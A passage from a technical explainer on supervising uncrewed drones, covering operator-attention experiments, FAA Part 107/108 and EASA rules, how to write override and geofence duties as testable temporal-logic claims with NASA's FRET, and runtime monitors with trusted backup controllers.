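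However, distracted operators did not always perform poorly. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1% below the best, apparently by switching back to the display at regular intervals. This worked because the vehicles rarely needed attention and could tolerate a short delay, but it would be dangerous for someone who had 8 seconds to stop a drone.

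Supervisors need to understand what the software is doing, and explanations can help. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had 30 participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans in ranked order, and the participant chose one. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it had not taken some information into account. Participants chose better when the interface showed the agent's reasons and uncertainty as well as its plans. Their workload and response times did not increase.

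That result concerns a choice the person was already considering, but a supervisor watching several drones gets unrequested explanations about drones they were not thinking about. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem with both novice and expert operators in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They warn that rich explanations tend to overload people and worsen their understanding of the situation. Explanations probably work best when they accompany a decision the supervisor has to make and are otherwise kept out of view.

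All of these experiments used simulated vehicles, so the participants knew that nobody could be hurt. They also knew that something was likely to happen, because experiments rarely involve weeks of monitoring without an event. Real supervisors may be slower to notice a fault they have never seen before.

### How American rules state the duty

The current US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require an individual, the remote pilot in command, to be able to direct the aircraft. Nobody may fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

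The FAA has begun to grant such waivers at a ratio of four drones to one pilot. Las Vegas police received one in September 2025 and the New York Power Authority in January 2026, and 12 more public-safety agencies followed under a quicker process, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. Often only one of the drones needs much attention, as when a pilot watches an emergency call through one drone while software flies the drone it replaced back to its dock. But the waivers also cover four simultaneous inspections or patrols, which is closer to the situation that fan-out describes.

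The security company Titan Protection (2026) announced a similar approval for flights up to 100 feet above the ground or above an obstacle. Its software filters the sensor data before the pilot sees it, dismisses wildlife, weather and moving vegetation, and passes on only verified incidents involving people or vehicles. This reduces the pilot's workload, but the pilot then depends on the filter to learn of a problem. Rain is irrelevant to detecting intruders but may be a hazard to the aircraft, so warnings about the flight itself need a separate route to the pilot.

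In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which nobody on the ground can follow by eye. Part 108 would move most responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither position would require a pilot certificate.

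The job titles can mislead, because the person who watches the drones, and whom most people would call the supervisor, is the flight coordinator. The operations supervisor is more like a chief of operations. According to the proposal's preamble, which DroneXL (2025) quotes, this person is the "final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's aircraft. The company's procedures have to specify before the flight whose decision stands if a flight coordinator wants to land a drone and the operations supervisor wants it to continue.

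DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. If the FAA accepted instructions that did not require one, the aircraft could fly with nobody monitoring it. Morgan, in *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule*, also lists the role as required only where the aircraft's design calls for it. The proposal would therefore allow a human to be on the loop for one drone model and out of the loop for another.

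The proposal does not set a number of aircraft per person. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises section 108.210(b) as barring an operator from assigning a flight coordinator more aircraft than the coordinator can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. Pilot Institute, a training company, adds that the manufacturer's instructions would have to state the ratio of aircraft to coordinators. The FAA would also evaluate plans to fly several drones at once case by case. Other figures in the proposal, such as 100 aircraft for a delivery permit and 25 for aerial surveying, cap the size of a fleet, though readers sometimes mistake them for a ratio of aircraft to coordinators.

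The words "emergency conditions" greatly affect the ratio of drones to supervisors. In the worked example, one person could manage 15 drones in normal conditions but only two when all of them needed help within 30 seconds. A manufacturer that calculated the ratio from average workload would get the wrong number.

Part 108 would also change how a person can control a drone. The design could not rely on a stick, yoke or throttle, which would rule out the hand controllers that hobbyists use. A coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. This would have prevented the mistake behind the climb to 734 feet, which was a throttle stick left in the wrong position. But it might have made the Notre Dame team's August 2023 flight harder to save, because a command to fly to a certain altitude could have relied on the same wrong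 altitude reading.

In its review of the public comments, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported industry groups' objection that the restriction effectively rules out traditional piloting. Drone U's *Part 108* recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions. But manual flying takes practice, and a coordinator who does it twice a year, using delayed video, may do more harm than the automation. A manual override makes sense where the operator also pays for someone to practice using it regularly.

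Training is a weak point of the proposal. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the particular model of drone within the previous 12 months. DroneXL (2025) later reported that Pilot Institute had told the FAA that dispatchers in crewed aviation need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while flight coordinators would have no comparable standardised test. In *The Fine Print of Part 108*, Ernst argues that companies competing on price will set their own training at "just good enough". Coordinators and dispatchers do different jobs, so 200 hours may not be the right figure for coordinators. But five hours on a reliable drone may include no emergencies, which are what the coordinator is there to handle. A better requirement would be based on the number of faults a trainee has handled, mostly in a simulator.

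The proposal would also cap duty at 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. Not all of that time would be spent watching a screen, but participants in the boredom experiment struggled to stay attentive within four hours. Limiting continuous watching would address that problem more directly than limiting the working day.

The final rule may differ on any of these points. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that, as the deadline approached, the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the text in a review that began on 10 July.

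### How European guidance states it

The EU's drone regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, a narrower meaning than most engineers give the word. A drone that plans its own route is not autonomous in this sense if a person supervising it can override it. In an autonomous operation, the operator must assign the pilot's duties to other people or parts of the organisation.

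At Level 1 of EASA's AI classification, the system assists a person, for instance by highlighting a possible obstacle, and the person decides. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) divides each of the higher levels in two. At Level 2A, the system carries out tasks under a person's direction, and the person keeps full authority. At Level 2B, the two share the work, and the person supervises and can take over. EASA calls Level 3 advanced automation. At Level 3A, the person has limited authority and uses it when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, nobody supervises in real time.

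The step from Level 2B to 3A matters most for supervision. At Level 2B a person is supposed to notice problems the software misses, while at Level 3A the person relies on the software's alerts, so the quality of those alerts largely determines whether the supervision has any value. Many drone operations with a human nominally on the loop are probably closer to 3A than their operators think, because a person supervising several aircraft mostly reacts to alarms.

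EASA's levels in Europe indicate how much scrutiny a system's human oversight should get, while Part 108 in the United States would determine who in a company is answerable for it. Neither specifies how quickly a supervisor must notice a drone that is leaving its area, or what fraction of interventions must succeed.

### A person on every flight, or automation and a responsible company

The case for having a person watch each flight is that designers don't foresee every problem. A failsafe responds to a fault that somebody anticipated. On the Notre Dame team's August 2023 flight, the remote pilot caught an error that the software had missed. People also know things that the software cannot sense, such as that a road has just filled with evacuees. And a person on duty can make a trade-off that no rule covers while it can still make a difference.

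Opponents of constant watching can cite the same evidence used to define a supervisor's job. At 15 m/s, a drone travels over 110 metres farther before braking if a person takes 8 seconds to respond than if software brakes within half a second. People also supervise less well as the automation improves, because someone who sees one fault a month has little reason to pay attention and little practice in responding. Requiring a person on every flight may therefore provide someone to blame for an accident more reliably than it prevents one.

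The FAA accepts much of this. In its preamble to Part 108, it argues that the drone industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, and that the pilot's role will continue to shrink. *Drone Normalization* (2026), an FAA strategy report, describes automation as a way to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions". In the report, the FAA also expects companies to evaluate the automation through safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, recording incidents and correcting their causes. There is a good argument for giving companies this duty, because they can change the software, the training and the number of drones per person, and a coordinator who misses an alarm in the thirteenth hour of a shift cannot.

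But a company acts before and after a flight, not during it as a coordinator does. Making the company responsible can therefore replace a coordinator only if it leads to automation that handles what the coordinator would have handled, and the proposal's requirements for this are uneven. Operators that need a certificate would have to have a safety management system, but those flying under a permit would not, even though a delivery permit can cover up to 100 drones. Operators would have to report losses of control, unplanned landings and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. Flights that a coordinator rescued before any of that happened would be at least as informative, since each one reveals something the automation missed.

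Much of the disagreement is about whether the automatic response can fail for the same reason as the flight. If a drone drifts because its position estimate is wrong, a geofence that uses the same estimate will not detect the error, and a person with a separate view of the aircraft may be the only independent check. An independent position source could also do that job, without lapses in attention. Continuous watching adds little for faults that the software can reliably detect and handle with a safe pause, so an operator can reasonably keep a few people on call instead. But someone has to look for errors that raise no alarm, and a coordinator who is alerted only when the software detects a problem will not be looking.

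## Writing limits and supervision duties as testable claims

A testable claim specifies in advance the conditions, the required behaviour and a threshold, so that a recorded flight can show the claim to be false. Most rules in ordinary language leave room for disagreement. For example, two people can watch the same recorded flight and disagree about whether a coordinator was in charge of a "safe" number of drones.

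### From a vague sentence to a claim

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers. Eleven concern overriding a robot or shutting it down, and one of these would let the operator "assume partial or full manual control". A drone team might write more simply that "the pilot can always take control". No flight could show that claim to be false, because it doesn't define what counts as taking control or set a time limit for doing so.

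To make a claim about operator override testable, the team first has to replace "always" with operating conditions. In PX4, stick movements don't override a multirotor during a critical battery failsafe, and they have no effect in autonomous fixed-wing flight. In Offboard mode, according to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, manual control is disabled except for changing modes. An operator can also turn manual control off completely with a setting described in PX4's *manual control*. A workable claim might therefore cover a PX4 multirotor that is airborne in Offboard mode, with manual control enabled, a working transmitter link and a valid position estimate.

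Each condition in a claim excludes some cases, which the team still has to deal with. For example, a drone without a position fix can't enter Position mode, so the team needs another claim about what the pilot can do in that situation.

The trigger is the event that starts the clock. In Offboard mode, the natural trigger is the moment the remote pilot moves the mode switch to Position. The measured time then includes the radio delay, and the clock starts even if the command is lost on the way. Starting the clock when the autopilot receives the request would be easier to log, but would miss the delay and any lost commands.

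The required response is that the autopilot enters Position mode, which is a weaker claim than the pilot "taking control". During the climb to 734 feet, the drone was in a manual mode and following the throttle stick, but the pilot was not really in control. A second claim can be that, with the sticks centred, the drone slows to below 0.5 m/s within 7 seconds of the switch. Braking from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² takes about 5 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds for the mode change and any delay in starting to brake.

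The deadline for the mode change should be based on the space available for stopping, not on how quickly the drone already responds. At 15 m/s, each second of delay adds 15 metres to the stopping distance. If the team has set aside 15 metres for delays in the radio link and the autopilot, the deadline is one second.

The team then chooses the signals to measure, which here are the time the switch moved, recorded at the transmitter, and the time the autopilot's mode changed. Two clocks that differ by half a second would make a one-second test unreliable. So would a log that records the mode only twice a second, since a change that first appears at 1.2 seconds could have happened at 0.8.

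Finally, a threshold determines whether the measured delays pass. For this claim, every delay must be 1.0 second or less. If the clocks may disagree by up to 0.1 seconds, a careful tester passes delays up to 0.9 seconds, fails those above 1.1 and treats those in between as undecided. A team could instead claim that 99% of overrides succeed, but no single flight could falsify a claim about a rate, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

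The vague sentence now reads, "While a PX4 multirotor is airborne in Offboard mode, with manual control enabled, a working transmitter link and a valid position estimate, the autopilot enters Position mode no more than 1.0 second after the remote pilot moves the mode switch to Position." This version is much longer and covers much less, but a tester can now detect when the drone violates it.

Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, made similar conversions for a drone simulator. They turned the requirement that drones flying together have laterally separated flight regions into a test for a separation of 10 metres. A simulated mission passes only if all its chosen properties hold from beginning to end. This replaces the common practice of judging a simulation by watching it.

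### Three patterns in temporal logic

Software can check a claim once someone has written it as a formula. Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at one moment, such as "the drone is inside its area". Temporal logic adds operators for when a statement has to hold. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes versions for physical systems, which attach time limits to these operators. With time in seconds, ◇[0,1] *p* means *p* is true at some moment within the next second, and □[0,5] *p* means it is true throughout the next five. An arrow, *A* → *B*, means "if *A*, then *B*".

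The simplest pattern is never leaving the area. If *d* is the drone's distance from the edge of its operational volume, positive inside and negative outside, the formula is

□ (*d* ≥ 0).

A single position outside the permitted area makes the formula false for the whole flight. The check should use the aircraft's true position from the simulator, because a drone with a faulty position estimate could log positions inside the area while flying outside it.

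Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating runtime verification into an automated UAS traffic management system*, wrote a similar formula requiring drones to stay between two latitudes, along with 123 others for drones, ground stations and a traffic-management server. Noisy readings and missing radio messages made some verdicts switch back and forth between true and false, so they added filters. A formula for changes in air pressure, for instance, reports a fault only after four bad readings in a row. They preferred missing some faults to raising false alarms, which make people distrust a monitor. That is reasonable for a warning, but it changes the claim when testing a hard limit. With the same filter on the latitude formula, a drone could be outside the limits for three readings in a row and still pass.

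The second pattern covers the override:

□ (*override* → ◇[0,1] *position_mode*).

At every moment, if the pilot moves the switch, the drone is in Position mode within a second. However, a drone that enters Position mode for a tenth of a second and then goes back to Offboard also satisfies this formula. A stronger version is

□ (*override* → ◇[0,1] □[0,5] *position_mode*),

which requires the drone to enter the mode within one second and stay there for five. This version would wrongly fail a flight in which the pilot deliberately chose another mode after three seconds. The tester can add an exception or, more simply, ask the pilot to leave the switch alone.

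For approvals, the formula is

(¬*start*) W *approved*.

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W is the "weak until" operator. The restricted action does not start until a person has approved it, and if approval never comes, the action never starts. Ordinary "until" would be a mistake here because it also requires approval to arrive eventually, so a flight in which the supervisor rightly refused would count as a breach.

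This pattern suits a decision with a human in the loop. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) also describes an on-the-loop arrangement, in which a rescue drone starts delivering a flotation device on its own and a person may cancel the delivery. For that arrangement, the team needs a formula like the one for overrides, with a deadline for abandoning the delivery.

The approval formula also has a gap. Once the supervisor has approved one delivery, the formula stays satisfied, so the drone could make a second delivery without asking. The team wants each delivery to have its own earlier approval, but the simple logic used here cannot express "for every" over a changing list of deliveries. A practical fix is to number the deliveries and check a copy of the formula for each.

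### FRETISH and FRET

Engineers easily make mistakes when they write such formulas by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and then generates the formulas. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of FRETISH, in which a requirement has up to seven fields. Scope, condition, probability and timing are optional.

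| Field | What it specifies | Entry for the override claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode or period in which the requirement applies | Blank, meaning the whole flight |
| Condition | The event or situation that calls for a response | upon position_requested |
| Component | The part of the system that must respond | the autopilot |
| Shall | A fixed keyword | shall |
| Probability | The least or greatest allowed chance of the response | Blank |
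| Timing | When the response must occur | within 1 second |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy position_mode |

The completed sentence is "Upon position_requested the autopilot shall within 1 second satisfy position_mode". If *o* stands for the request and *p* for Position mode, FRET's formula has the form

□ ((¬*o* ∧ X *o*) → X ◇[0,1] *p*) ∧ (*o* → ◇[0,1] *p*),

where ∧ means "and" and X means "at the next time step". The part before the second ∧ covers every moment at which the request goes from absent to present. The rest covers a request that is already present when the log begins, which people writing by hand tend to forget. Time limits in such formulas usually count steps, so with ten log entries a second, the 1 has to become a 10.

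In a FRET requirement, "upon" starts the clock only when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies the requirement at every moment the condition holds. If the switch stays in the Position setting for a minute, a drone that obeyed at first but slipped back into Offboard mode after 20 seconds would violate the "whenever" version but not the "upon" version. If the writer leaves the timing blank, FRET defaults to "eventually", so an override that takes effect ten minutes late still meets the requirement.

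The scope field is also easy to get wrong. If the requirement starts with "in offboard mode", FRET enforces it only while the drone is in Offboard mode, but the required response takes the drone out of that mode.

Experts also make these mistakes. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, needed three attempts to write one requirement for an aeroplane's autopilot. If the aircraft was banked by more than 30 degrees when a mode called roll hold engaged, the autopilot had to set its reference angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. Their first FRETISH version applied only at the moment the combined condition became true. They noticed the problem in FRET's simulator, where a user sets the variables step by step and sees whether the requirement holds. The second version applied whenever the condition was true, but still left the moment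 of engagement implicit in a variable. The third made roll hold the scope and required the response immediately on entering that mode.

In *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) used FRET with ICAROUS, NASA software for flying drones without constant supervision. They planned to turn the formulas into monitors that run during flight. The original rule required the drone to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruding aircraft. In FRETISH, the aircraft in flight mode shall always satisfy "horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50". A drone exactly 250 feet away at the same height obeys the English rule but breaks the formula. The difference is harmless here, but it shows why someone should compare the two versions line by line. Dutle and colleagues also point out that FRET's variable names are arbitrary, so a person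 still has to connect "position_mode" to the right field in the drone's log.

FRET also cannot supply the numbers. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, converted 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 time steps in another, while "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from an expert who had run dressing experiments. Over ten weeks, the team spent about ten hours with the expert clearing up vague wording. They warn that a valid formula isn't necessarily a correct requirement. For example, two of their requirements ended up with the same formula, although one was about listening for the user's speech and the other was about the robot going silent when the user spoke.

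FRET can also check whether any system could meet a whole set of requirements at once. Chakraborty and colleagues used this check to find a conflict between a requirement that the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately and others that it use several means of communication before confirming. A drone team could use the same check to discover that its area limit and its minimum distance from people sometimes can't both hold, if the team also writes down where people may walk. However, the check doesn't always finish, and several of the checks on the dressing robot ran out of time.

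Rewriting requirements in FRETISH seems to help people discuss them as much as it helps with mathematical analysis. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner working on an aircraft engine controller found the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the originals. The same paper lists the lack of "for every" and "there exists" as a limitation, and *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) confirms that FRET doesn't support the richer logic that would provide them. Teams writing requirements for several drones and many approvals will soon run into this limitation.

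### How far a flight is from breaking a claim

A formula evaluates to true or false, but testers often want to know how close a flight came to the opposite result. The robustness value measures this. It is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it, and its absolute value is the margin.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 5 metres inside its fence, and its logged distances from the fence are 12, 8, 6, 4 and 7 metres. Subtracting 5 from each gives margins of 7, 3, 1, −1 and 2. Since "always" fails if a single moment fails, the robustness value is the smallest margin:

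ρ = min (*d* − 5) = −1 metre.

The drone broke the claim by one metre, even though its average distance from the fence was 7.4 metres.

The value of "eventually" is the largest margin, because one good moment is enough. For "and", the value is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" it is the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. In the ICAROUS rule, an intruder 240 feet away horizontally and 70 feet vertically gives margins of −10 and +20, so the value at that moment is +20 feet. At the next moment, the intruder is 230 feet away horizontally and 45 vertically, so the margins are −20 and −5 and the value is −5 feet. The value of "always" over both moments is −5 feet.

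Margins in metres and seconds are not comparable, so testers can divide each margin by a reference value before combining them. Falling 1 metre short of a 5-metre limit then counts as −0.2. A drone is either in Position mode or not, so the mode itself has no margin. For the override claim, testers can instead measure how early or late the mode changes. With a 1-second limit, a change after 0.7 seconds gives a margin of +0.3 seconds, and a change after 1.4 seconds gives −0.4 seconds.

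Robustness values are calculated from the log, so they don't reflect violations that the log misses. If the log had missed the fourth reading in the fence example, the smallest margin would have been +1 metre and the drone would have passed the test. At 15 m/s, a drone logged once a second moves 15 metres between readings, which is three times the required distance from the fence. Fifteen readings a second would reduce the gap to one metre.

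The number is most useful when a flight passes. If one flight stays 40 metres inside the fence and another stays only 20 centimetres inside, both pass, but an engineer would want to look at the second. Low values can also guide a search program towards possible breaches.

### Flights that test nothing

An "if … then" formula is true when the "if" part never happens, which logicians call vacuous truth. A flight in which the pilot never touches the switch therefore passes a test of the override formula, though it gives no information about overrides.

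Suppose a team simulates 200 flights, and the pilot overrides the drone once in each of 50 of them. The drone obeys in 48 and ignores the pilot in two. A program that only evaluates the formula "if the pilot overrides, the drone obeys" counts the 150 flights without an override as successes, so it reports 198 successes out of 200, or 99%. The drone obeyed 48 of the 50 overrides, or 96%, so its failure rate is 4%, four times the reported rate.

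A simulated test can satisfy a limit without testing it if the conditions under which the limit applies never occur. Agrawal and colleagues prepared a simulated search-and-rescue mission at a beach with the wind set to 15 miles per hour, but one of the listed properties limited the drones' drift only when the wind was 23 miles per hour or more. In that configuration, the property holds however far the drones drift. Their platform can also generate variants of a test with stronger winds, which would be needed to test the limit.

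Adding a probability to a requirement can hide the same problem. Suppose pilots override the drone in 1% of flights and it never obeys. The requirement "with probability of at least 0.95, if the pilot overrides, the drone obeys" is still met, because 99% of flights contain no override. When Mavridou and colleagues added probabilities to FRETISH, they avoided this by placing the probability after the condition. The requirement then becomes "if the pilot overrides, then with probability of at least 0.95 the drone obeys", which this drone violates.

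The test oracle, the procedure that labels each trace, therefore needs a third label, "invalid", besides pass and fail. A trace is invalid for a claim if the trigger never occurred under the operating conditions, a needed signal is missing, or the log stops too soon. For example, if the log ends 0.4 seconds after an override, before the drone has responded, it can't show whether the drone would have met a one-second deadline. Each label applies to only one claim, so a flight without an override is invalid for the override claim but still fails the area claim if the drone leaves its area.

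Invalid traces can hide failures. The override claim applies only when the transmitter link is working. If the tester judges the link by whether the autopilot received the command, every lost command makes the trace invalid, and none is counted as a failure. The link's state needs a separate measurement, such as a signal sent at regular intervals whether or not the pilot touches the controls. Teams should also publish the number of invalid traces and the reasons for them.

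When a drone needs approval to make a delivery, a flight without a delivery may be a success. If the drone asked to deliver a flotation device, the supervisor refused and the drone did not deliver it, the drone obeyed the limit. If it never found anyone to rescue, the flight is invalid as a test of that limit. The oracle can distinguish these flights only if the log includes requests as well as deliveries.

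A mistake in writing a formula can make it true of every possible flight. Hammer and colleagues looked for such errors by using a program to check whether anything could satisfy each formula and whether anything could satisfy its negation. If nothing can satisfy the negation, the drone can't violate the formula. They also ran the formulas on recorded flights, then inserted faults into the data to see whether the results changed. A drone team can do the same with little effort by taking a log of a successful override, delaying the mode change by two seconds, and checking that the oracle now reports a failure.

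### Duties that resist a formula

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) stated that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could use to certify a system. FRET now automatically translates a structured sentence into a formula, but people still have to agree on what the original sentence means.

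The British rules of the air, as discussed by Sogokon and colleagues, contain about 15,000 words. An earlier project translated only three passages into temporal logic. One of these requires two aircraft to turn right if they are approaching head-on and there is a danger of collision. Suppose another aircraft approaches at 15 degrees from straight ahead and the drone turns left. If "head-on" means within 20 degrees, the drone broke the rule. If it means within 10 degrees, the rule did not apply. A team can test both readings and report the flights for which they give different results, but it has no authority to decide which reading is the law.

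A requirement that refers to a pilot "of sufficient skill" is harder to make testable. Sogokon and colleagues judge that requirements of this kind can't yet be formalised. Such a requirement is almost impossible to falsify, because if a pilot fails to recover a drone, the manufacturer can always reply that the pilot wasn't skilled enough. A test team can avoid this by defining the group of pilots before the test, for instance as people with 20 hours on that model who have passed a certain exercise. The claim then concerns only those pilots, and any failure among them counts against it.

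"Adequate awareness" is harder still, because it concerns a state of mind. One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues collected for their taxonomy is that users should have an "adequate understanding" of the automation they monitor. The five specialists they interviewed all considered it essential to monitor how people perform, but found it difficult. A system can measure someone's physical actions, but not easily their intention or understanding. Mavridou and colleagues left situation awareness out of their list of categories because it is a mental outcome that depends on several kinds of requirement at once. Instead, they included requirements for things that support it, such as showing the drone's status and explaining its recommendations. These are testable, but people can still fail to notice a correct display, as in the French ground-robot experiment.

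### Measurable stand-ins for awareness

Testers usually measure a proxy for awareness instead of awareness itself. In a simulator, they can time how long a supervisor takes to respond to an alarm. They can also ask short questions during the task, called probes, such as which drone has the least battery or where the second drone will go next.

There is a good case that such stand-ins are enough. Awareness matters in supervision because of what it enables a person to do, so a supervisor who repeatedly stops the right drone in time is doing the job, whatever their mental state. Society already accepts this kind of evidence in driving tests, where an examiner can't observe "reasonable care" directly and instead judges how a candidate drives using an interpretation of the rules.

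Critics answer that a system can satisfy a testable rule without achieving the rule's purpose. In a well-known case from self-driving cars, Mobileye replaced the vague duty of reasonable care with precise rules, such as rules for safe following distances. According to Sogokon and colleagues, critics objected that these rules focus on not causing accidents, when the aim should be to avoid them altogether. A car could obey every rule and still hit someone whose mistake it could have allowed for.

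Drone supervision has its own versions of this problem. A supervisor under pressure to respond quickly can learn to press "hold" at every alarm without reading it. An interface designer who knows the probe questions can put the answers in large type and leave out everything else. Operators who answer correctly may also still act incorrectly. In the second French experiment, two operators understood that the robot was returning to base and still tried to finish their task first.

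Defenders of stand-ins can reply by designing better ones. Suppose a trial includes 20 alarms for drones that are about to leave their area and 20 for drones that are about to turn back by themselves. A supervisor who stops every drone gets all 20 real alarms right but also stops 20 flights for no reason, so a test that scores responses to both kinds of alarm reveals this habit. Testers can also change the probe questions between trials and check whether people who answer them well also intervene better.

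This reply works better for rejecting a design than for approving one. If trained supervisors need 20 seconds to respond when only 6 are available, the design has failed under any theory of awareness. Responding in 5 seconds shows that they can handle the situations in the trial, but they may still be confused by an event that nobody thought to include. It therefore makes sense to keep the original duty written next to the measurable test that stands in for it, and to have an experienced examiner watch some of the trials for problems the measurements don't capture.

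### Five claims

The supervisor's claim in this table uses response time as a stand-in. Agrawal and colleagues used the 10-metre separation, and the other thresholds are examples that a team would replace with its own.

| Claim | Signal | Threshold | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stays well inside its fence | Distance from the fence, using the simulator's true position | At least 5 metres at every reading | One reading below 5 metres |
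| The drone obeys the pilot's mode switch in the stated operating conditions | Time from the switch movement to the logged change to Position mode | At most 1.0 second | One valid override with a later change or none |
| The drone does not start a delivery before a person approves it | Numbered requests, approvals and delivery starts | Every start has an earlier approval with the same number | One start with no matching earlier approval |
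| Two drones keep apart during a shared mission | Horizontal distance between their true positions | At least 10 metres while both are airborne | One reading below 10 metres |
| A trained supervisor stops drones that are about to leave their area, without stopping the rest | Time from each alarm to a hold command, in a trial with 20 real and 20 harmless alarms | A command within 6 seconds for at least 18 real alarms, and for no more than 4 harmless ones | Three late or missing responses to real alarms, or five unnecessary stops |

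## Monitors that enforce limits in flight

Unlike a test oracle, which labels a flight after it ends, a runtime monitor checks a property during the flight and triggers a response when the property fails or is about to fail. It can therefore stop a breach that nobody predicted, if it acts early enough and the response is safe.

### An untrusted navigator with a trusted backup

Navigation software often contains learned parts whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance. Runtime assurance lets such software fly the drone while a monitor checks a property several times a second. When the property is about to fail, a switch gives control to a much simpler, trusted backup. Near a fence, the backup might just brake and hover.

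Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and credit Sha (2001) with the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity". The backup only has to keep the drone safe, so it can navigate much less well than the software it replaces and can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

The standards organisation ASTM publishes requirements for runtime-assurance systems in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function, which can be a neural network, an open-source autopilot or anything else not developed to normal aviation standards. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must stay within and an earlier threshold at which the monitor must act. Any violation of the bounds, such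 as a fence crossing, counts as a failure of the runtime-assurance system even if the navigator caused it, because the system is there to handle navigator errors.

With such a monitor in place, the team has to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the switch to the backup works, and that the backup is safe from wherever it takes over. It no longer has to show that the navigator itself behaves safely. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a suitable monitor and backup must exist at every operating point where the navigator may fly. If the monitor works at speeds up to 15 metres per second but the backup can brake safely only from speeds up to 12, the team has to improve the backup or forbid speeds above 12.

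The new claim is easier to test. A tester can replace the navigator with a program that flies at the fence at full speed from every angle, which is a harsher test than waiting for the real navigator to make a mistake. The result still holds after the developer retrains the navigator, as long as the new version stays within the speeds and other conditions the test assumed.

The navigator's quality still matters because it determines how often a handover is needed. If one handover in a thousand fails, a navigator that causes ten handovers per flight will breach its limit about once in 100 flights, while one that causes a single handover every 100 flights will breach it about once in 100,000 flights.

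### Detecting the danger in time

A fence monitor has to trigger while the drone still has room to stop. The distance it needs is the stopping distance from the earlier calculation for a human supervisor, with the monitor's delay as *t*, plus the possible error *e* in the drone's position:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* + *e*.

At 15 m/s with a 0.5-second delay, the drone travels 7.5 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while braking, so it needs 45 metres to stop. If its position estimate may be off by 3 metres, the monitor must trigger 48 metres from the fence.

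If a tailwind doubles the braking distance to 75 metres, the monitor must trigger at 85.5 metres. If it still triggers at 48 metres, and the drone is 3 metres closer to the fence than it appears, the drone will cross the fence at about 10.6 m/s and stop 37.5 metres beyond it. The operator could keep the 48-metre threshold by limiting the speed to about 10.9 m/s in that wind.

Large margins reduce the space for normal flight. In a field 200 metres wide, a 48-metre margin on each side leaves a strip of 104 metres, and an 85.5-metre margin leaves only 29. A margin that changes with the drone's speed wastes less space, since less than 10 metres is enough at 5 m/s in calm air.

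The delay has to include any filtering of the monitor's inputs. In *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues describe a geofence monitor that General Electric built on a separate chip to constrain an open-source autopilot. The monitor declares a breach only after three consecutive position readings show one, so a single bad reading doesn't end the flight. If readings arrive five times a second, waiting for the second and third adds 0.4 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 6 metres.

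The team also used a NASA tool, CoCoSim, to check a block-diagram model of the monitor. For each block, engineers write down what they assume about the inputs and what the outputs must satisfy, and the tool searches for a proof or a counterexample. It proved four of the six blocks correct and found counterexamples for the other two, because the engineers had not adequately limited the size of a fence and had mishandled the precision of position calculations at its edge. After they corrected the model's parameters, the tool proved all six. These proofs cover only the model's calculations, so they don't show that the finished chip receives a correct position or that the drone can brake in time.

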